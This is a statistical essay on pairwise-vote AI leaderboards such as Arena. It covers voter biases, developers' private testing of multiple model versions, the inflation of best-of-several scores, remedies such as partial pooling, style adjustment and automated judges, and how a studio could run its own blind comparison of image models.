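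Mood and style may matter too. Guo and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to abstract artwork and to faces with negative expressions. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, call reward models "inherently non-neutral value functions", since their makers design them to encode particular objectives. A model trained to score well could therefore serve an artist poorly if the artist wants a bleak or deliberately ugly picture. This evidence comes from reward models, though, so it shows only indirectly how people vote.

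In video, voters also respond to sound, as the gap between Google's Veo 3 with and without it showed. Users may want sound, but the side of the screen an output appears on is never a good reason to choose it. In May 2026, Arena reported that in comparisons it had inserted into ordinary chats, voters favoured the output on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both biases on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The vision leaderboard ranks models that read images, not models that make them, and the changelog lists no similar check for image or video generation.

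If a site chooses sides at random, a preference for the left side doesn't favour any model, but it shrinks the gaps between ratings in the same way as careless voting. The advantage for models from the same company is more serious, because random placement can't cancel it. Arena also adjusts some of its chatbot ratings for writing style.

### Does it matter who votes?

If two groups of voters, such as hobbyists and designers, have different tastes, the ranking depends on each group's share of the vote, just as it depends on the mix of prompts.

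Little is known about how often this happens with image models. Zhu and colleagues found no sign that designers divide into groups with opposing tastes, but that is little evidence about differences between professions, countries or age groups. Arena's correction to GPT Image 2's launch score suggests that early voters had somewhat different preferences or prompts.

Arena describes its voters as a global community that includes AI enthusiasts, students, researchers and developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that developers are overrepresented, and notes that a sample of 33,000 chatbot conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. This shows what people ask about, but not which answers they prefer. In November 2025, Arena introduced rankings for eight occupational fields, but these group chatbot prompts by subject rather than grouping voters by job,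 so a designer can't use them to find out what other designers chose.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers can benefit from the votes in ways that ordinary users can't see. Singh, Nan and colleagues investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using about 2 million votes. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and traced anonymous models in them to their developers.

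Meta had 27 anonymous model versions on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. The researchers found another 16 from Meta on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main site, while the start-up Reka had one and academic laboratories had none. The developers could see how each version performed and didn't have to publish the scores of the ones they dropped.

One of Meta's models reached second place, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It turned out to be a version called "Experimental" that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was adding the downloadable version to its site. Arena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for the public to inspect.

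The rating belonged to a different model, so a Llama user who relied on that ranking would have been misled even if every vote was honest and the rating exact. Selecting the best of many scores causes a separate problem, which can arise even when the developer releases the same model it tested.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits two identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200 and publishes only the higher measured rating. By chance, each copy's measured rating is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. Both are too low one time in four, and the developer publishes 1190. The rest of the time, at least one is too high, and the developer publishes 1210. The published rating is therefore 1205 on average, 5 points above the true rating.

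With five copies, all come out low only once in 32 times, and the average published rating is about 1209. Real sampling errors follow a bell curve, so among many copies a few can be much further off than the rest.

The table shows how far, on average, the best score exceeds the true rating when all versions are equally good. It uses the standard error from the earlier calculation, 347/√n points for n votes, and assumes the versions' errors are independent.

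| Identical versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 13,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 7 points |

When a developer tests several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest rating, that rating tends to be too high because chance helped the version win. Each extra version adds less to this excess than the one before, and collecting four times as many votes halves it. A published confidence interval doesn't include this effect, because the formula assumes the developer tested only the winning version.

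Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that reads images, to Chatbot Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the 17-point difference could easily be due to chance. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so the two versions probably differed in quality.

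### Luck or a better model?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation to estimate how much testing several versions of a model raises the best score, but it reports the result inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for testing 20.

Either figure requires much more variation than luck would produce. For the best of 10 versions to be 100 points above average, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. With 3,000 votes per version, sampling error would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from the assumption that some versions are really much better than others.

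Arena made this point in its reply, saying that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, the highest-rated of 50 identical versions was about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. The table above gives 14. Ties could explain the difference, because they make individual vote results less variable.

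Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that real differences between versions are not a source of error, because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. The distinction between real differences and luck is sound, and in a realistic case both raise the winner's score. Suppose 27 versions have true ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The winner will score about 24 points above the average version, with about 17 of those points due to real differences and 7 to luck.

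Fresh votes will gradually remove the 7 points of luck, but not the 17 points. For someone who wants to know which released model Arena's voters prefer, those 17 points belong in the rating. Singh and colleagues object partly on grounds of fairness. A company that can test 27 versions will find the one that voters like most, while a rival with one submission has to guess. In another of their simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one in this way.

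The version that Arena's voters like best may also not be the best for other uses. If 27 versions of an image model differ mainly in how glamorous they make people look, testing them on the public will select for glamour.

Neither side has published the scores of the private versions, which would settle how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues had no access to them, and Arena gives them only to the developers. Arena has made a good case that luck adds little once a model has thousands of votes, but it hasn't shown that the real differences between private versions were small, or that choosing among them made the models better outside Arena.

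### When the number of tests is secret

Nobody outside a company knows how many versions of a model it tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many the company could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing.

The gain from testing several versions depends on how similar they are. On a fixed set of test questions, two identical models get identical scores, so testing both gains nothing. Versions that usually make the same mistakes offer fewer chances of a lucky score than unrelated ones. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

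The method was applied to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked chatbots by their answers to fixed questions. Of 394 leads over the next model down, 391 were too small to be convincing even assuming no hidden testing. One of the remaining three would not be convincing if the company had tried as few as three versions.

Similarity between private versions offers less protection on a leaderboard based on votes. Each version gets its own prompts, opponents and voters, so chance affects even identical copies mostly independently, as it did with the two copies of Aya Vision 8B.

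### Unequal access to votes

Private testing also gives developers data. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, the share of Arena's prompts that reached them rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Developers can learn from the prompts what voters ask for, though appearing in more comparisons doesn't by itself raise a Bradley–Terry rating.

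To find out how much training on Arena data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
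| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge didn't improve. Arena correctly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automated judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much from human votes. Singh and colleagues don't report a test with voters. But the experiment shows that a model can become much better at Arena's kind of prompt without improving generally. Prompts also recur on the site, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month.

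One dispute, over the share of votes that open models have received, is mainly about which models count as open. Arena rejected a claim that the share was only 8.8% and put it at 40.9%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives about 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that anyone can download but whose developers keep other parts secret. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

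### What has changed since

Arena also denied that private testing was a secret. LMSYS (2024) published rules in March 2024 that allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. But in its reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that companies could test several versions, which suggests that the rules had not been clear about this. Arena also said that every developer had the same right to do so, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

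Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to a fixed number of private versions at a time, such as three, but the policy contains neither rule. It requires only a fifth of comparisons to be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public models.

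Arena has made other rules stricter. A company that wants a score published before a model's general release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. This addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

Arena labels models it has tested anonymously "preliminary" until they receive enough fresh votes, however many versions the company tested. Its first proposal was narrower, requiring 2,000 fresh votes only if the company had tested more than 10 versions at once. The current policy doesn't set a number of fresh votes for removing the label.

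If the early votes still count, an 11-point excess from 3,000 votes would fall to about 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to about 1 point after 30,000. By then, the launch announcements would be long out of date. Microsoft AI announced second place for MAI-Image-2.6 on 10 August 2026, the same day Arena added a preview version of the model to its leaderboard. Arena lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes, so people must have cast those votes before the announcement.

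Arena earns money by selling evaluations to developers, so it has an interest in keeping them happy. Singh and colleagues had an interest of their own, because several of them worked for Cohere.

### Private tests of image models

Companies also test image models privately. TestingCatalog (2026), a site that reports on unreleased AI products, found three anonymous versions of what appeared to be a new OpenAI image model on Arena in early April 2026. They were called "packingtape-alpha", "maskingtape-alpha" and "gaffertape-alpha". GPT Image 2 joined the leaderboard on 21 April. Two other codenamed models, Chestnut and Hazelnut, had appeared in December 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5.

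Luck in choosing among three versions can't explain GPT Image 2's launch lead of 242 points. If three identical versions each received 3,000 votes, the highest of their ratings would be only about 5 points too high on average. With 50 identical versions, it would be about 14 points too high.

Choosing among several versions of a model can change the ranking when the top models are close. On Artificial Analysis' image leaderboard in September 2026, the top two models were 6 points apart, and each had a margin of error of about 9 points. If a developer could choose the highest-rated of 10 identical versions with margins of that size, it would gain about 7 points on average, enough to move from a narrow second place to first.

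The main evidence about private testing and unequal access to votes comes from chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't cover image or video generation, and no one has published how many private versions of image or video models developers have tested or how much they gained. The study of attractive faces concerns images, but its leaderboard was simulated. The calculation for the best of several scores applies equally to chatbots, images and video, because it depends only on the number of versions and the error in their scores. Researchers would have to measure separately for each kind of model how much developers gain from real differences between versions, or from training on what voters like.

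## How can performance in each use case be measured better?

Leaderboards can split the votes by use, fit a richer statistical model, get more information from each voter, or replace voters with software. A buyer can also run a private test.

| Remedy | What it improves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate category ratings | One rating no longer mixes different uses | Wide margins of error in small categories |
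| Partial pooling | Small categories become less erratic | Real specialists look more ordinary |
| Extra terms in the Bradley–Terry model | Ratings can allow for ties, bad outputs or style | More assumptions to check |
| A predicted ranking for each prompt | Users don't need a category that fits their work | The predictions need a very large set of votes |
| Ranking four outputs at once | Each voter supplies more information | Each vote takes more effort |
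| Automated judges | Comparisons become cheap and fast | The judge may miss what users care about |
| A blind test on one's own briefs | The prompts and judges match the work | Staff time |

### Separate ratings for each category

Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of votes. A category with a tenth of the votes therefore has margins about √10, or 3.2, times as wide. If a model has 40,000 votes overall and 4,000 in one category, its margin is at least ±3 points overall and at least ±11 in that category.

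The increase is smaller for models with very many votes, because the uncertainty in their opponents' ratings matters more. In December 2025, Arena gave a margin of ±7 to an image model with 8,871 votes and ±3 to one with 649,795. The square-root rule alone would have put the second margin below ±1.

Alibaba's AI Arena requires at least 10,000 comparisons per model before it reports a rating, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era*. Applying that rule to each of seven categories could take 70,000 comparisons per model.

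Narrower uses need even more voting. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that requests for SQL, a database language, made up 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would have to collect around a million votes in total. Even 5,000 SQL votes would give only a rough ranking, because with 130 models they provide about 77 per model, which leaves margins of nearly ±80 points.

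### Partial pooling

A model's overall rating also says something about its performance in each category, because models that are good at one kind of image are usually good at others. Partial pooling starts from the overall rating and moves part of the way towards the category rating:

pooled rating = overall + w × (category − overall)

w = t² / (t² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the category rating, and t is the standard deviation of the true differences between models' category and overall ratings. The weight w is close to 1 when the category has many votes and close to 0 when it has few.

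Suppose a model has a well-established overall rating of 1200 but scores 1260 for packaging, and t is 15 points.

| Votes on packaging | Standard error | Weight on the category rating | Pooled rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 0.36 | 1222 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 0.85 | 1251 |
| 30,000 | 2 | 0.98 | 1259 |

With 300 votes, the category rating alone has a typical error of 20 points. Using the overall rating instead lowers this to 15 points, and using the pooled rating lowers it to 12.

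An operator can estimate t from the ratings. Suppose the differences between category and overall ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and each difference has a standard error of 20. Sampling error then explains 400 of the variance of 625. The remaining 225 is t squared, so t is 15.

Partial pooling reduces the average error across many models, but it tends to underrate a model that is unusually good at one use. If the model in the example really is 60 points better at packaging, its pooled rating after 300 votes will be about 38 points too low on average. Publishing the unpooled rating as well would let readers spot possible specialists.

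The same idea can go directly into the statistical model, with a general strength for each generative model and an adjustment for each category. Arena's published extension of the Bradley–Terry model, in which several subsystems contribute to a player's strength, could serve as a template. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) extends the approach to voters by estimating each rater's reliability as well as each item's quality.

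### Ties and bad outputs

Instead of counting a tie as half a win for each side, the Rao–Kupper model, which dates from 1967, treats it as a separate outcome. It adds a constant c, which is at least 1:

P(A wins) = p_A / (p_A + c × p_B)

P(B wins) = p_B / (p_B + c × p_A)

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If the models are equally strong and c is 1.5, each wins 40% of votes and 20% are ties.

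Frick and colleagues also model the verdict that both outputs are bad. They add an imaginary bad model with a strength of 1, so that

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + p_A + p_B)

If A and B have strengths of 2 and 1, voters should reject both outputs 25% of the time. If the strengths are 8 and 4, voters should reject both only 8% of the time. A is twice as strong as B in both cases, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry rating would show the same gap.

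This would be useful for functional design, where buyers need to know how often neither output is good enough. Frick and colleagues tested the model on chatbots, but it could also be applied to images, because Arena and AI Arena already let people reject both. The result would still depend on voters noticing the faults.

### Correlated strengths

The 2024 statistical framework for ranking chatbots also models ties, and it allows models' strengths to be correlated. Suppose the quality of A's and B's outputs varies from prompt to prompt, with standard deviations s_A and s_B and covariance c_AB. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of

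√(s_A² + s_B² − 2c_AB)

The chance that model A beats model B depends on A's average lead divided by the standard deviation of the difference in their quality. If each model's quality has a standard deviation of 100 points, the standard deviation of the difference is about 141 for unrelated models and 63 for related models with a correlation of 0.8. The same average lead therefore counts more than twice as much between the related models. This could explain why votes between related chatbots are more decisive than their ratings imply.

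The correction made little difference to the overall ranking of chatbots, but that doesn't show how much it would matter for images.

### Adjusting for style

Arena's text leaderboard can estimate how much of a chatbot's rating comes from its writing style. LMSYS published the method in August 2024. It adds terms for length and formatting to the gap between two models. With length alone, the gap becomes

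R_A − R_B + g × (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

where g is the estimated effect of length in points. If g were 100, an answer three times as long as its rival would gain 50 points from its length. Subtracting this effect leaves the ratings the models would have if their answers were equally long.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) reports that length mattered much more than headings, lists or bold text. After the adjustment for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

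The adjustment can remove real quality along with style. A chatbot that explains its reasoning may give longer and better answers, and votes alone can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. A similar adjustment for images could account for attractive faces or bright colours, but it would have the same problem. For video, adjusting for whether a clip has sound would make more sense, at least for film-makers who add their own.

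### A ranking for each prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicts how models would rank on a particular prompt, even if nobody has voted on it. Frick and colleagues took a language model and replaced the part that produces text with a layer that produces one rating per chatbot. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes covering 130 chatbots. On the Elo scale, its predictions follow the formula

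P(A beats B on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B(z) − R_A(z))/400))

This is the ordinary Elo formula, except that each rating now depends on the prompt z.

The researchers tested the predictions on 41,507 votes that they had kept out of the training data. A single overall ranking predicted these votes better than a coin flip, and switching to the best prompt-specific ranking improved the predictions by several times that amount.

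A company could rank models for its own work by averaging the win rates predicted for its past prompts. It wouldn't need to collect votes on those prompts or generate any answers. In tests on Chinese and mathematical prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the best ranking the data allowed.

Frick and colleagues also built a router, which sends each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted rating. In January 2025, the best of four versions scored 1389 on Chatbot Arena, 25 points more than the strongest chatbot it could choose from. That implies it would win about 54% of votes against that chatbot. One version tended to choose OpenAI's o1 for maths and Google's Gemini for creative writing, so the gain came from differences in performance between uses, which a single ranking does not show.

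These tests covered only text. Arena has millions of image votes that could train a similar system, but the benefit might be smaller because rankings differ little between its image categories. The system also needs votes on each model it rates, so it can't rate a model that has just been released.

### Ranking four outputs at once

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *K-Sort Arena* that people can take in several images or videos faster than several texts. Their site shows four outputs for each prompt. Voters can rank all four, which gives six pairwise results, or choose the best, which gives three.

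K-Sort Arena estimates each model's strength and the uncertainty in that estimate, and updates both after each vote. The displayed score is the estimated strength minus three times the uncertainty, so a new model starts low and can climb as votes accumulate.

The pairing rule starts with the model that has had the fewest comparisons. It then looks for opponents with similar scores, but also favours pairs that have rarely met. The formula printed in the paper adds the difference in scores, which would favour unequal opponents. Subtracting the difference matches the researchers' description:

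value of a pair = −|S_A − S_B| + √(ln n / m)

Here n is the number of comparisons so far and m is the number of times the two models have been compared with each other. After 1,000 comparisons, the second term is 2.6 for a pair compared once and 0.8 for a pair compared ten times. The pair compared once therefore has priority unless its scores are at least 1.8 points further apart than the other pair's.

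The researchers report that, in a simulation with 50 models, K-Sort Arena found the right order with 716 votes, while Elo needed 11,692, or 16.3 times as many. But each K-Sort Arena vote compares four outputs instead of two, which takes more work.

| What is counted | Elo | K-Sort Arena | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 11,692 | 716 | 16.3 |
| Outputs generated | 23,384 | 2,864 | 8.2 |
| Clicks, if ranking four outputs takes four | 11,692 | 2,864 | 4.1 |
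| Pairwise results | 11,692 | 4,296 | 2.7 |

The saving is still substantial, especially for video, where generating outputs is expensive. However, the simulated Elo system paired models at random and updated ratings one vote at a time. Arena uses a Bradley–Terry fit with a better pairing rule, which would be a stronger baseline.

Faster voting would make small categories more practical, but the simulation assumed one true order for all prompts, so it didn't test rankings by use. Four-way votes may suit some uses better than others. Ranking four paintings is quick, while checking the small print on four labels or watching four 15-second clips takes concentration.

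By early 2026 the site had more than 1,800 image votes covering 35 models, or about 200 appearances per model, which is too few to split into several categories. Its early voters were professors and graduate students, whose guidelines weighted aesthetics and how well the output matched the prompt equally. A packaging company would probably want different criteria.

### Automated judges

Human voting is too slow for developers who want to test every small change to a model. An automated judge can compare thousands of outputs without waiting for voters, and its operator can choose prompts that cover rare uses.

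In GenArena, Li and colleagues use a judge that chooses between two images. It sees each pair twice, with the images' positions swapped the second time. If it chooses the same image both times, that image wins. Otherwise, the result is a tie. A Bradley–Terry fit then turns the results into ratings.

The researchers compared this method with scoring each image separately, using seven image-editing models. The pairwise ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with LMArena's public ranking, compared with 0.36 for the separate scores. Both figures are very uncertain because there were only seven models. Rough 95% confidence intervals are 0.3 to 0.98 for the pairwise ranking and −0.5 to 0.87 for the separate scores.

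The two rankings also came from different judges. The pairwise ranking used Qwen3-VL 8B, while GPT-4.1 gave the separate scores, most of which the researchers took from earlier papers. Comparing the two rankings therefore doesn't isolate the effect of judging in pairs.

A second experiment does, because it used Qwen3-VL 8B both ways. The table shows how often its choices matched people's.

| Task | Scoring separately | Judging in pairs |
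|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| Editing images (EditScore-Bench) | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Generating video (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Judging in pairs helped on every task, but the judge was still much less reliable on image and video generation than on editing. The 0.86 correlation comes from editing, so it is weak evidence that the judge can rank art or film models.

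*VIF-Bench* (2026) tests models that combine several reference images. Its two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked the models in the same order. This agreement makes it less likely that one judge's quirks decided the ranking, but both judges could still be wrong if they overlook the same faults.

### Why agreement with an overall ranking isn't enough

A judge can match an overall ranking without being able to tell which models are best at a particular use. Suppose models' general quality has a standard deviation of 100 points, and their special ability at design adds or subtracts an independent amount with a standard deviation of 25. If a judge measured general quality perfectly but couldn't detect the special ability, its scores would still have a correlation of 0.97 with the true design ratings.

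That judge would easily separate a strong model from a weak one. But if two models had the same general quality and one was better at design, the judge would choose between them at random. A useful test would therefore compare the judge's choices with human votes on design prompts, using models of similar general quality.

GenArena's results by task show how much an overall ranking can hide differences between uses. Its correlation with LMArena was 0.87 for basic edits and 0.80 for edits that require reasoning, but only 0.50 for combining several reference images. The judge agreed with people almost as often on that last task (66%) as on basic edits (68%), so judging errors probably aren't the main reason for the lower correlation. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason is LMArena's simpler prompts.

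Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 led OpenAI's GPT Image 1 by 61 points on basic edits but trailed it by 273 points when combining reference images. These gaps imply that Qwen would win 59% of comparisons on the first task and 17% on the second. Someone who needs the same product or character in a series of pictures would care most about the second figure.

*K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses human votes to correct an automated judge. The judge ranks a new model's output alongside four outputs that people have already ranked. The more closely its ranking of those four matches the human one, the more the result changes the new model's score. In one test, the corrected method put FLUX.1-dev in fifth place, as human voters had, while the uncorrected judge put it third. More than 90% of evaluations needed fewer than 90 outputs from the new model.

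However, the researchers first discarded human votes that differed too much from the overall leaderboard. Of the 24 possible rankings of four outputs, their rule keeps only the leaderboard's order and the three that swap two adjacent outputs. This removes careless votes, but also votes from people who had good reasons to disagree. If the top model misspelled a slogan and a voter put its poster last, the rule would delete that vote. A judge corrected using the remaining votes may reproduce the overall ranking well and still be poor at finding models that are especially good at one use.

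### How a studio could choose a model

Suppose 80% of a studio's briefs are for packaging and advertisements, and 20% are for illustrations. The studio is choosing between GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, the top two models in both the commercial design and art rankings on Arena in November 2026.

| Category | Share of the studio's work | Lead of version 2.5 | Expected score of version 2.5 |
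|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial design | 80% | 23 points | 53.3% |
| Art | 20% | 4 points | 50.6% |

If the studio weights the expected scores by its own mix, version 2.5 gets 0.8 × 53.3% + 0.2 × 50.6%, or 52.8%. With more than two models, the studio should keep the win rate for each pair because, as *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) notes, weighted win rates may not fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores.

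The 52.8% is only a starting point, because Arena's prompts and voters may differ from the studio's. Arena also tested version 2.6 at the "medium" quality setting, which the studio may not use. A blind test on the studio's own briefs would address both problems.

The number of votes needed depends on how large a preference the studio wants to detect. If designers' true preference for one model is p, the approximate number of independent votes is

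n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

This gives the test an 80% chance of producing a 95% confidence interval that excludes an even split.

| True preference for the better model | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52.8% | 2,500 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

The studio would need far too many votes to confirm Arena's small difference, which would hardly affect its work anyway. A test with 200 votes could reliably detect a 60% preference, and a preference that large might justify a higher price.

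The studio should use 200 different briefs, 160 for design and 40 for illustration, and collect one vote on each. If votes on the same brief had a correlation of 0.2, ten votes on each of 20 briefs would be only as informative as about 71 independent votes.

Each model should produce one image per brief, at the settings the studio would use. Several designers should share the voting, since their tastes differ. They should see the brief but not the models' names, and the software should randomly choose which image goes on the left. At 30 seconds per comparison, the voting would take less than two hours in total.

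Suppose version 2.6 wins 116 of the 200 votes, or 58%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The studio's designers seem to prefer it, although Arena's voters slightly preferred version 2.5. Partial pooling can combine the two results. Version 2.6 is about 19 Elo points behind on Arena but 56 points ahead in the studio's test, which has a standard error of about 25 points.

If gaps on the studio's briefs typically differ from Arena's by 30 points, the pooled estimate puts version 2.6 about 25 points ahead, which implies a 54% preference for it. If the typical difference is only 15 points, it puts them almost level. Version 2.6 is a reasonable choice at the same price, but the evidence doesn't justify paying much more for it.

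The same images can also show how often each model makes mistakes. If 10 of a model's 200 images contain a wrong word or logo, its error rate is 5%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points.

A film studio could use the same method, but it should compare short assembled scenes so that judges can see whether characters and locations stay the same. Scenes take longer to make than single images, and with about 50 from each model, the studio could reliably detect only a strong preference, with judges choosing one model's scene around 70% of the time.
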